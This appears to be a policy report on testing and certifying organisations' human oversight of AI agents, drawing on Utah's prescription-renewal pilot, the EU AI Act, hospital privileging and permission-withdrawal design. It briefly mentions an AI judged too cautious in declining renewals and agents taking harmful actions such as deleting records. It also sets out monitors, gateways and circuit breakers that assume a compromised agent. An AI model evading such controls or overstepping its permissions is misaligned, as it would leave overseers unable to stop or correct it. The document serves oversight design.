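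Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review each of these recommendations agreed 91% of the time, and either the first or a second doctor agreed 97% of the time. When the AI did not recommend renewal, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time. These were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

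After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence of benefits yet, and outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the wider programme included three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on. Doctronic's own agreement ran until that month, with no automatic renewal.

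#### Who is on probation

Doctronic's agreement lists how often the AI and the doctors agree as a benchmark but sets no minimum. For Legion, which also renews prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would meet neither requirement.

A high minimum agreement rate isn't necessarily better, though. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful doctors agree on about nine cases in ten, an AI will struggle to reach 98% agreement with careful reviewers. It would reach 100% with a doctor who approved everything without reading it.

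Like proctoring, the Utah pilot mainly tests whoever does the work. The agreement requires Doctronic to have the expertise to use its AI responsibly and an effective plan for monitoring risks, but it doesn't require any test of whether the reviewing doctors notice bad renewals. The number of cases is also small for detecting rare harm. An agent that takes a harmful action an average of once in 2,000 cases has an 88% chance of completing 250 cases without taking one.

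The doctors' skill matters less as the phases progress. In the third and final phase, they see at most 10% of renewals, and only after the pharmacy has received them. They might still notice a pattern of mistakes, but they would miss most isolated ones. The pilot therefore comes to depend mainly on the AI's reliability, together with pharmacists and patients, who can ask for a doctor's review.

#### Probation for the payments company

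The payments company could put its agent and its reviewers on probation together. At first, the agent would propose changes to bank details and reviewers would decide whether to approve each one. The company would plant some faulty changes, because the first few hundred real ones might all be harmless. Someone else would recheck some of the approvals. Next, the agent would make the changes itself, but reviewers would check all of them before the next payments went out. After that stage, the company would consider checking only a sample.

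The agent would move to the next stage only if its rate of harmful changes were low enough and the reviewers' catch rate were high enough, with both thresholds set in advance. The reviewers would have to reach that catch rate at the next stage's volume of changes, since someone who catches 90% of faults at 50 changes a day may catch far fewer at 300. Each new permission would need its own probation, and a serious failure would move the agent back to an earlier stage.

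### Senior staff as overseers

Companies may put their most senior people in charge of oversight without testing how well they do it. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The reported plan came from an email that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, sent after several outages.

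*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied requiring this sign-off. The company also said that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. The reports are therefore weak evidence of what Amazon does, but it is easy to imagine other companies adopting such a rule, because they already know who their senior engineers are.

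Seniority is a reasonable first guess at who will oversee well. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed hidden defects more often than beginners did. If the payments company's reviewers caught harmful changes at the same rates, the company would lose about $43,000 a month with the first agent under the advanced group and about $83,000 under the beginners. But the study's groups were tiny, and even the smaller loss is more than twice the $20,000 the company will accept.

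Senior engineers are also short of time. Spending two minutes on each of the agent's 10,000 monthly changes would take them about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs. If a company added this to their existing work, they could also end up too busy to review the changes properly.

Senior staff can more easily refuse a change when a deadline is close and a manager wants it approved, an advantage that a seeded test doesn't measure. But hospitals don't let surgeons skip focused evaluation because of experience or reputation, and companies have no better reason to exempt senior engineers from the test. The payments company could start with its senior staff as reviewers, plant faults among the changes they check, and keep the reviewers who find them.

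## Who checks an organisation's oversight of AI, and who could?

The payments company writes the faults it plants among the changes its reviewers check, counts how many they miss and decides whether the score is good enough. Because it saves staff time if the reviewers pass, it has more reason to be lenient than an outsider would. As of December 2026, no widely used scheme appears to require an organisation to prove, before it gives an agent more autonomy, that its overseers catch harmful actions.

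Five existing schemes come closest:

| Scheme | What the deploying organisation must do | Does anyone check beforehand? | What a check would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep logs, for high-risk uses only | No | Compliance, if an authority investigates later |
| Singapore's framework for agents (guidance) | Nothing binding | No | Whatever the organisation chooses to audit |
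| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI (guidance for US hospitals) | Nothing binding | No, though they planned a voluntary certificate | Not specified when they announced it |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber (access to a restricted ability) | Show who it is and why it wants access | Yes, the developer | Identity and purpose |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary certificate) | Run a documented system for managing AI | Yes, a paid auditor | Mostly procedures and records |

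### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act splits oversight between the developer (the "provider" in the Act) and the organisation deploying the system (the "deployer"). Developers have more duties than deployers. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

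Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deploying organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the authorities.

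The requirement for authority could help an engineer cut off an agent at night without waiting for a manager. But Article 26 sets no measure of competence. A company could train its reviewers and formally put them in charge without ever finding out whether they notice bad changes.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act requires too little of deploying organisations. They write that developers have to specify oversight measures, but deploying organisations do not have to put them into practice. This claim may be too strong, and a court could read the duty either way. Article 26 requires organisations to follow the developer's instructions, and it refers to their freedom to organise resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that lawmakers expected them to implement those measures.

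Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine a similar imbalance in who has to deal with automation bias. The developer must help overseers be aware of it, but the deploying organisation sets their workload. A reviewer with 300 changes to check in a morning may know about automation bias and still approve most of them unread.

The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deploying organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even here, the Act sets no test of their competence, and it allows exceptions for police, border control and asylum.

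#### When the duties begin

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but none of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms.

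Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. Developers often replace the models behind their agents, so whether an agent stays exempt may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

The same regulation weakened organisations' related duty to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

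#### What the authorities can check

Most agents will probably fall outside these rules. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or serves a listed purpose, such as deciding who gets into a school or helping a judge. Correcting customer records at a payments company is probably not on the list. The boundaries are also hard to draw. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study by the AppliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

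Developers of high-risk systems mostly judge for themselves whether they comply, and no regulator has to approve a system before it goes on sale. Some systems need an independent assessor. The 2026 regulation created a category for assessors of "Agentic AI", but they will assess the developer's product, not the organisation that uses it.

Once a system is on the market, national authorities will be able to demand documents, enter business premises and inspect without warning. An inspector could in principle watch reviewers at work, but neither article specifies what catch rate to expect. The forthcoming technical standards may not help much either, since the one on accuracy describes how to measure accuracy but sets no minimum. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that governments have enough technical staff to supervise agents properly.

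### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched its governance framework for agentic AI at Davos in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. An organisation can say it follows the guidance without a certificate or permission.

The framework focuses more on the quality of oversight than the EU's rules do. IMDA tells organisations to audit their human oversight regularly to check that it still works. The May 2026 version added advice to monitor how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous. If reviewers overrule an agent half as often as they did last year, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking its work.

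Case studies in the framework show how companies apply the idea to themselves. Dayos, a business software company, scores each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The answers put the request in one of three tiers:

- For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it. A designated reviewer later audits a selection of cases.
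- For about 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault but an engineer must approve the repair.
- For the remaining 10%, including security changes, the agent does nothing.

Asking whether a person could realistically review each step is a good start, because many organisations promise more review than their staff have time for. But it does not show whether the engineers who approve repairs would spot a bad one. Dayos also puts access requests in the first tier, reasoning that staff can reverse them. Staff can revoke the access, but if the agent gave it to the wrong person, that person may already have copied the data.

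The drug company MSD has something closer to an oversight gate. It sorts its agents into five levels and won't allow the higher ones until it has finished building software that enforces company rules while an agent runs. This condition covers the company's own controls as well as the agent, but MSD also decides when it has met the condition.

IMDA collected these examples from the companies themselves. The examples describe who reviews what, but not how many errors the reviewers catch. IMDA is also writing guidelines for testing agents, but these would leave each organisation to test its own overseers.

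### Guidance for US hospitals

Hospitals might seem the likeliest place to find an outside check on oversight, since they already have inspectors and a long tradition of privileging. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on using AI responsibly. The Joint Commission (2025) lists its seven elements:

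- policies and a structure for governing AI;
- patients' privacy and transparency towards them;
- data security;
- continuing checks on quality;
- voluntary, anonymous reporting of safety problems involving AI;
- assessment of risks and bias;
- education and training.

The Joint Commission's chief executive described the guidance as a way for healthcare organisations to "self-govern with AI". A hospital can ignore the guidance without losing its accreditation, but it must carry out a focused evaluation when it grants a surgeon a new privilege.

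Anonymous reporting would help hospitals learn from one another's mistakes. It would be less useful for deciding which hospitals to trust with a more autonomous agent, because an assessor could not tell where the mistakes had happened.

The two organisations planned to follow the guidance with detailed playbooks and then a voluntary AI certificate, in a series of releases running into 2026. They did not explain in their announcement what a hospital would have to demonstrate. If the certificate requires only a policy and a training course, it will repeat a weakness of ongoing evaluation, which many hospitals have on paper but do badly. The Joint Commission could do better with little extra effort. Its inspectors already visit the hospitals it accredits, and they could ask staff there to demonstrate shutting down an AI tool.

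### Access to dangerous abilities

Some AI developers restrict access to abilities that could help criminals. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber for people who use its models to find and fix security weaknesses. The same abilities can help someone break into computer systems, so OpenAI wants to know who is using them. At launch, individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for a team.

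These checks address deliberate misuse. They help establish that a customer is a real security company with a legitimate reason to use the model, but they do not test whether the company could stop an agent that started probing the wrong network. Both versions of the payments company would presumably pass an identity check, because even the engineer who has never tested the backups is giving their real identity.

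Still, the developer has already locked an ability, set conditions for unlocking it and accepted that some customers will go without it. It could add a condition about oversight, such as a shutdown drill, without building a new system.

### Certificates for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for organisations that develop or use AI, published in December 2023. Organisations that follow it set up a management system, meaning policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a routine for correcting problems. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, because the International Organization for Standardization, which helped write the standard, does not issue certificates.

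The auditors first read the company's documents. They then interview people and look at a sample of records to check whether staff follow those documents. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter yearly audits in between. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies.

An audit covers more than paperwork, because an auditor can discover that staff ignore a policy. But the auditor compares the company's conduct with its own procedures, and the standard sets no minimum catch rate. At the payments company with one busy engineer, an auditor would probably notice that nobody had written down how to shut off the agent. The company could fix this by writing a procedure and still take 50 minutes to stop the agent in a drill.

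A company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a customer should check whether those include the team that runs the agent.

### Certificates for an agent's autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that would state the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent can operate. The levels are their five user roles, from operator to observer. A government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company could issue the certificate, as long as it was independent of the developer. The process would work like this:

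1. The developer gives the certifier a working copy of the agent, set up privately for testing. It also submits an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent will behave at a stated level and no higher.
2. The certifier runs its own private tests to see whether the agent behaves as the developer has described.
3. If it does, the certifier issues a certificate for that level. If it doesn't, the developer must submit a new version of the agent, the autonomy case or both.
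4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's other technical details, where other developers and agents can read it.
5. If the developer changes the agent's model, prompts, tools or working environment, it has to renew the certificate. A small change could go through a quicker review.

The renewal rule is a strength. An agent that gains a tool for editing databases can do new kinds of damage, and the old certificate would no longer cover it.

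Feng and colleagues suggest using an "assisted evaluation" to work out an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it succeeds often enough, the certifier places it at the highest level, where the user only observes. If it falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with more help each time, first approving or rejecting the agent's requests, then giving advice, and so on until the agent reaches the required success rate. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed. Placing an agent at the lowest level could take five rounds, so the certifier may start from its best guess of the level.

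Under this procedure, a clumsy agent would get a low autonomy level because it would need a lot of help, even if it never asked permission before doing something dangerous. The level would depend on ability, which is supposed to be separate from autonomy. The certifier would need another test to see whether the agent stops at the right moments.

The certificate would test the agent, not the overseer. A person takes part in the assisted evaluation, but only to help the agent finish its tasks, and the certifier does not count how many harmful actions that person lets through. Feng and colleagues recognise why this matters in another context, noting that an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs a simple approval to do so pose similar risks if the user can just give the approval. The two versions of the payments company could buy the same agent with the same certificate and get very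 different levels of protection.

However, an oversight gate could use the same procedure. Certificates already depend on the agent's working environment, which could include the reviewers, monitor and backups. The deploying organisation would then submit an "oversight case" of its own, and the certifier would test it by planting faults.

### A licence for medical AI

In November 2025, Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that generative AI be licensed much as states license doctors. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a fellow, summarises the proposal. The FDA's current process suits a product that comes from one manufacturer and does one narrow job, such as flagging suspicious spots on a lung scan. It suits generative AI less well because one company may build the model, another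 adapt it and a third add tools.

| Stage | Who is in charge | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| "National board examinations" for AI | Ideally a new federal board; the FDA could keep its role before products reach the market | The AI's competence at defined tasks |
| Supervised pilot, like a doctor's residency | An accredited implementation centre | The AI in real care, under that centre's staff |
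| Local privileges | Each hospital's AI governance committee | How the AI works at that hospital |
| Yearly review | The licensing board | The AI, on updated tests and its clinical results |

The implementation centres would be health systems with particular expertise in AI. A licence would then list the functions the AI may perform, the patients it may serve and how much autonomy it has, with guidance on how clinicians should supervise each function. Within those limits, each hospital would grant its own privileges, monitor its own results and withdraw a privilege if those results were poor.

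Most of this tests the AI. The pilot would inevitably involve the centre's supervisors as well, but they are likely to be among the best in the country. Suppose an AI sends out one wrong prescription in 200 and the centre's doctors catch 90% of them. Patients there would receive one wrong prescription in 2,000. At a hospital whose doctors catch 40%, patients would receive one in about 333, six times as many, from the same licensed AI. (The numbers are invented.)

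An oversight gate would fit into the local privileges. A hospital's committee could refuse to let the AI perform a function because the hospital's own doctors had missed too many planted errors, even if the licence allowed it. As summarised, though, the scheme only asks the committee to vet how the hospital sets up the AI and to monitor quality, not to test the supervisors. With such a test, the hospital would also be judging its own oversight.

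Liability might give a hospital a reason to judge strictly. Under the proposal, the hospital and the supervising clinician would be liable when the AI performed higher-risk functions or had only a restricted licence. Developers would become liable as the AI gained autonomy in lower-risk work. The hospital would then have less financial reason to supervise well, although it might still be the only party able to notice a problem.

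### Four possible checkers

An oversight gate needs someone to run the tests, and each candidate has a different weakness.

| Checker | Access to evidence | Independence | Cost | Incentive to pass the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | Best: staff, logs and backups | None | Lowest | Strong, because passing saves staff time |
| The developer | Good on the agent, poor on staffing and backups | Partial | Low per customer once the test exists | Strong, because more autonomy usually means more use |
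| A paid assessor | Whatever the contract allows | Partial, if the organisation chooses and pays it | High | Fairly strong, because it wants repeat business |
| A public body | Potentially very good, with legal powers | Usually the best | High, for taxpayers or through fees | Weak, though it may face political pressure |

#### The organisation itself

An organisation understands its own work best. Its staff know that a change of bank details on a Friday afternoon is riskier than one on a Monday, and they can write faults that look like real mistakes. They can also test every month, using little more than their own time.

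Nobody outside sees the tests that went badly. A team that has promised its managers a faster process may decide that the first test was unfair, repeat it and report only the second result. Putting a separate audit department in charge of testing would help, provided its head does not answer to the manager who wants to drop the approval step. The company with one busy engineer has no such department, so the engineer would both set and take the test.

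#### The developer

Developers can see things that even the organisation may not have noticed, such as the approved prompts and disabled permission checks in Anthropic's figures. With a customer's consent, a developer could also repeat Anthropic's experiment by inserting fake dangerous commands into the customer's ordinary work and measuring how many the staff refuse.

This could be the cheapest seeded test, because the developer would build it once and offer it to thousands of customers. But it would measure only what happens inside the developer's product. If the payments company's reviewers check changes in their own database the next morning, the developer cannot see how well they do. Some customers will also refuse to let a supplier look at their staff's decisions.

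A developer has some reason to be strict with a large customer, because it suffers if the customer's agent destroys a database and the newspapers report it. But telling the customer to keep approving every action its agent takes is certain to lose the developer revenue, whereas the disaster may never happen.

#### A paid assessor

Assessors can compare one organisation with many others. Someone who has watched 40 shutdown drills will know whether a four-minute shutdown is fast, and will probably know of more things that can go wrong than any one company does.

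Assessors depend on their clients for evidence and income. A client can show an assessor its best team, or prepare the reviewers in the week before a visit. It can also switch to a more forgiving assessor the next year. The manufacturer's paid audits of esketamine clinics have the same problem. A regulator or an industry body could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning assessors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a common fund. The contract should also give the assessor direct access to logs and the right to visit unannounced.

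#### A public body

Public bodies can compel an organisation to hand over evidence, and they usually gain nothing by approving its oversight. They can also enforce a decision to withhold approval, whereas a company can often ignore an unfavourable verdict from a private assessor.

A public body would face two main difficulties. It would need staff who understand agents, whom other employers pay far more, and there may soon be hundreds of thousands of organisations to check. Licensing each driverless-vehicle operator is manageable because there are few of them. For ordinary agents, a public body could probably test only the riskiest permissions and a sample of the rest. Official inspection does not guarantee quality either, but a second, independent inspection at least shows how much the first one missed, as it did with the hospital accreditors.

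### What a credible check would combine

The checkers could share the work, with the organisation doing most of the testing because a reliable result needs dozens of planted faults. So that it couldn't hide failures, the organisation would register each test with an outsider before starting and report every result.

An assessor could then check whether the reported score is believable, which takes far fewer planted faults than establishing the score. Suppose the payments company reports that its reviewers catch 90% of bad changes. The assessor could plant 20 new ones without warning over several weeks, and ask for an investigation if the reviewers miss five or more.

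| True catch rate | Chance that the reviewers miss five or more of 20 |
|---|---|
| 90%, as reported | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 60% | 95% |

The check would almost always catch a greatly exaggerated score and would rarely fail an honest company, but it is much less likely to catch a small exaggeration. Repeating it each year would help, since a company whose true rate was 80% would have about a 75% chance of failing at least one of three checks. An honest company would have a 12% chance of doing so, so a failure should lead to a longer test before any penalty.

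At least one person in the company would have to know about the planted changes to reverse them before the next payments went out. That person should not be a reviewer or the reviewers' manager.

The assessor also needs the logs, because planted faults give no information about changes that reviewers never open. If the company claims to review 60% of changes to bank details, the assessor could pick 300 changes at random and look for evidence of a review. This would estimate the share reviewed to within about six percentage points. The logs should come straight from the database or the developer, because a spreadsheet prepared by the company may leave out days that reflect badly on it. Neither the agent nor the reviewers should be able to edit the logs.

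The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for checking an organisation's oversight of AI. An assessor who comes once a year might find that the logs from the first half of the year have been deleted. Organisations should keep logs at least until the next check is complete.

The assessor would finish with an unannounced shutdown drill and watch staff restore a backup. Small companies would find even this limited programme expensive, so a developer could supply ready-made faults and a safe copy of the agent for the drill.

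A useful certificate would list the agent and its model, the permission, the most changes the reviewers can handle in a day, the measured catch rate and the date of the test. Customers would learn very little from a certificate that only called the payments company a responsible user of AI. A useful certificate would also lapse if the developer replaced the model, as Feng and colleagues' certificates would, or if the company lost a large share of its reviewers.

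A public body would then retest a small random sample of the organisations that had passed, without showing its inspectors the assessor's findings. If an assessor's clients kept failing the retests, the public body could stop that assessor from issuing certificates. This would give assessors a reason to be strict that does not depend on their clients' goodwill.

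## How would an agent's permissions be withdrawn?

A hospital that loses confidence in a surgeon can review more of her cases, require a proctor to observe her, revoke one privilege or suspend her. She can contest the decision, and the hospital must report lasting restrictions to a national database that other hospitals check. An oversight gate would need similar procedures, but an organisation could lose a permission because of its overseers' failings even if its agent had done nothing wrong.

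### How hospitals take a privilege away

Suppose the surgeon who operates with a robot at Deaconess Hospital has a run of serious complications. The hospital would probably start with a focused evaluation. If it found that she operated safely by laparoscopy but not with the robot, it could revoke only her privilege to use the robot. CMS expects a hospital to tell the relevant departments about such a change, so the staff who schedule robotic operations would know not to book her.

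The main federal rules come from the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, part of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2021). The Act protects a hospital and its reviewers from most claims for damages over a decision against a doctor, provided that they:

- reasonably believed the decision would further good care;
- made a reasonable effort to find out the facts;
- gave the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or another procedure that was fair in the circumstances;
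- reasonably believed the facts justified the decision.

Courts presume that the hospital met these standards unless the doctor proves otherwise.

The Act also describes a hearing that always counts as adequate. The hospital tells the doctor what it proposes and why, and allows at least 30 days to request a hearing. It then gives at least 30 days' notice of the date. No one the hospital appoints to hear the case may be in direct economic competition with the doctor. The doctor can bring a lawyer, cross-examine witnesses and present relevant evidence even if a court would not admit it, and must receive a written decision with reasons. The Act does not require an appeal, though hospitals' own rules often allow one.

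This process can easily take two months. If waiting could put someone's health in imminent danger, the hospital may suspend the doctor immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. It may also suspend a doctor for up to 14 days without a hearing while it investigates.

### What hospitals must report

The National Practitioner Data Bank exists partly to stop incompetent doctors from moving to another state and hiding their history. Hospitals must report a restriction if it lasts more than 30 days and results from a review of the doctor's competence or conduct. They must also report a doctor who gives up privileges during an investigation or in return for avoiding one. The National Practitioner Data Bank's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions* explains how this works in practice:

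| Event | Must the hospital report it? |
|---|---|
| Suspension for poor care that lasts 31 days | Yes, even before a final decision |
| Suspension for poor care that lasts 29 days | No |
| After a finding of poor care, a proctor must attend certain operations for more than 30 days | Yes |
| A colleague reviews the records after each operation | No |
| The surgeon resigns during an investigation | Yes, even if she did not know about it |
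| The surgeon loses a privilege because she has done too few operations | No |

Hospitals must check the data bank when a doctor applies for privileges and every two years afterwards. If a hospital doesn't check and a patient sues it for malpractice, the court presumes that the hospital knew what was in the reports.

A hospital that fails to report faces a weaker penalty. The government must first investigate, give the hospital a chance to correct the failure and offer it a hearing. It can then publish the hospital's name, and the hospital loses its protection from damages for three years. The hospital pays no fine, whereas an insurer that fails to report a malpractice payment can owe up to $10,000.

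### Christopher Duntsch

The neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch operated on 37 patients in the Dallas area in about two years. ProPublica reports that 33 of them were injured during or after surgery, and that two died in hospital.

Duntsch started at Baylor Regional Medical Center in Plano in 2011. A surgeon who assisted at one operation later testified that he had at one point physically stopped Duntsch from continuing, and vowed never to work with him again. In February 2012, an operation left one of Duntsch's friends paralyzed from the neck down. The hospital kept Duntsch from operating for three weeks, then let him return for relatively minor procedures. His next patient, the schoolteacher Kellie Martin, bled to death.

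The hospital reviewed his cases and decided he had to leave. But it let him resign, with a letter stating that it had never restricted or suspended his privileges. According to ProPublica, the hospital had no duty to report him, because he left voluntarily and his leave had lasted less than 31 days. That holds only if the review of his cases no longer counted as an open investigation when he resigned. Texas fined the hospital $100,000 over the matter in 2014 and withdrew the fine a year later without explanation.

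Dallas Medical Center gave Duntsch temporary privileges before it had finished checking his references. He operated on two women on consecutive days in July 2012. One died and the other never regained her mobility. Within the week the hospital stopped him from operating, but it let him resign and did not report him.

A hospital made the first report to the data bank in January 2013, six months after refusing him privileges because of his work at Baylor. Another hospital, University General, still took him on that spring. The state suspended his licence in June 2013, and in 2017 a court sentenced him to life in prison.

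Better reporting might have stopped Duntsch in 2012. But University General took him on when a report was already on file, so a register's effectiveness also depends on what hospitals do with the information.

### Hospitals that have never reported anyone

From September 1990 to December 1993, about 75% of US hospitals reported nobody to the data bank, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. Around 2020, the Dallas television station WFAA found that only half of the country's 6,500 hospitals had ever reported a doctor, including 238 of the 662 in Texas. By 2023, roughly 45% of US hospitals had still never reported one, according to *3 loopholes incentivize hospitals to not report physician safety concerns* in Becker's Hospital Review.

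These figures make the improvement look larger than it is. A single report in 1995 permanently removes a hospital from the group that has never reported, so that group's share would tend to fall even if reporting never improved.

Some small or new hospitals may have had nobody to report. But a hospital that has cause to restrict a doctor for more than 30 days once a decade on average has only about a 5% chance of going 30 years without such a case. Hospitals also avoid reports by keeping suspensions short. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen told WFAA that some last 20 or 29 days. The agency that runs the data bank told the station that it had never formally investigated or penalised a hospital for failing to report.

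### What should trigger a reduction

An oversight gate should specify in advance which events reduce a permission, because a company that is saving money with an agent will find reasons to delay.

| Trigger | First response | What restores the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Failed seeded test | Cut the number of actions the agent may take | A longer test with new faults |
| Loss of key staff | Limit the agent to what the remaining reviewers can check | A test of the new team |
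| Serious incident | Suspend the permission involved at once | A known cause, repaired damage and a successful drill |
| Lapsed assessment | Let the permission expire | A new assessment |
| New model version that the overseer has not been tested on | Keep the old version, or require approval for the new one's actions | A test using the new model's typical mistakes |

A lapsed assessment or a new model is not evidence that the overseers did anything wrong. The data bank similarly excludes surgeons who lose a privilege for doing too few operations. Developers could make model changes less disruptive by announcing them early and keeping the old version available while customers test their reviewers.

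Reducing a permission should also be easier than restoring it. Under *AI-GRACE*, a protective response may narrow or suspend an agent's activity, but expanding it requires a new decision. The engineer on duty at night could therefore suspend the payments company's agent without the authority to turn it back on.

A permission that comes and goes every few days would be disruptive. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) discusses a similar problem in networks of agents, where a task can pass repeatedly between barely qualified agents, and suggests waiting periods before anyone reassigns the task. An oversight gate could likewise set a minimum period before a retest, and require a stronger result to regain a permission than to keep it.

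### How to remove a permission from a running agent

A written decision to withdraw a permission has no effect on an agent that still holds a working password. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes how to enforce such decisions for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers. The design assumes that an attacker has taken complete control of the agent, so its main controls work even if the agent ignores its instructions. An organisation could combine them as follows:

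1. **Credentials that expire.** The agent gets its own identity and a short-lived credential, a kind of temporary password. The organisation renews it only while the permission is valid. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a month averages about 14 an hour, so with a one-hour credential it would take at most about 14 more actions at its usual pace after renewals stopped.
2. **A gateway.** Every action passes through software that compares it with the current permissions. The gateway has to check the details as well as the type of action, since running three copies of a program and running zero are the same command with different numbers. A second check on the system that receives the command catches an agent that gets around the gateway.
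3. **Approvals for one exact action.** When a person approves an action, the gateway records a digital fingerprint of the tool and the details. The approval expires, and the agent cannot use it for anything else.
4. **Limits on volume.** The gateway caps the number of changes in a given period, along with the money the agent can spend.
5. **Circuit breakers.** If the agent keeps failing to fix the same problem or keeps attempting forbidden actions, the software stops it and hands the work to a person.

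For emergencies, Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, ends its sessions and cuts off its network access. The agent's program may keep running for a while, but it can no longer change anything through the gateway. Agents can pass work to other agents, so Tomašev and colleagues want a revocation to cancel every credential further down the chain of delegation.

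Podala Narasimha has not measured how well the design works, and acknowledges that a gateway can't check whether a permitted action is wise. For example, it could stop an agent from changing more than 100 accounts an hour, but it would still let through one wrong account number.

### Claude Code's return to manual approval

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode already returns to manual approval if the monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

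The two limits catch different problems. Suppose the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions at random. Three harmless actions in a row would then have a one-in-a-million chance of all being blocked, so three consecutive blocks probably mean that the agent keeps trying something the monitor classifies as dangerous. It would take about 2,000 harmless actions to produce twenty blocks, so reaching that limit sooner suggests a problem spread across the session. A breaker that tripped at the first block would be a nuisance, since about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, include at least one block.

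Manual approval may not be safer, because Anthropic's testers refused so few dangerous commands. A user who has just seen the breaker trip may be more alert than before, though perhaps not for long.

Handing control back to people makes even less sense when the agent's permissions are being reduced because those people reviewed its work poorly. A company whose reviewers have just failed a seeded test would do better to cut the number of changes, bring in other reviewers or stop the riskiest work.

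### Stopping without doing more damage

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave the work in a bad state, so someone else may need to finish it, just as a hospital that suspends a surgeon during an operation needs someone else to complete it.

If the payments company cuts off its agent after the agent sends a payment but before the bank confirms it, whoever takes over might assume the payment failed and send it again. The fictional bank in *AI-GRACE* avoids this by holding any payment whose status is unclear and checking its own records before anyone retries the payment. It also refuses new payments if it loses the record of what the agent has done.

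The payments company could plan for three kinds of stop:

- The agent accepts no new work and finishes the change it is making. This suits an expired assessment or the loss of a reviewer.
- The agent pauses at once and saves a list of what it has and hasn't changed. This suits a suspected error that someone needs to investigate.
- The company revokes the agent's identity immediately and repairs the half-finished work later. This suits an agent that is deleting records.

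Tomašev and colleagues similarly base their response to a failure on whether the failure is reversible. They would let software reassign a reversible task automatically, but would stop an irreversible, critical task immediately or refer it to a person.

Some work also has to continue without the agent. If a clinic suspended an AI system that renewed prescriptions, patients could run out of medicine unless doctors took over. At the payments company, making 10,000 changes a month by hand, at five minutes each, would take 833 hours, or about five full-time jobs. Few companies have five spare employees, so the company should decide in advance which changes come first, such as those for customers expecting a payment that week. It should also have staff make some changes by hand every month so that they remember how.

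### Who may appeal

The deploying organisation should be able to appeal, because losing the permission harms it. A reviewer whose job is at risk because of a test result should be able to appeal too. Customers may instead want to object when a company that mishandled their records gets its permission back.

The hospital rules are a reasonable model, but the deadlines should be shorter. The reduction in the agent's permissions would take effect immediately and stay in force during the appeal. The organisation would receive the evidence and the reasons, and someone with no financial stake would hear the case. If a developer ran the gate, neither its sales staff nor a competitor of the customer should decide the case.

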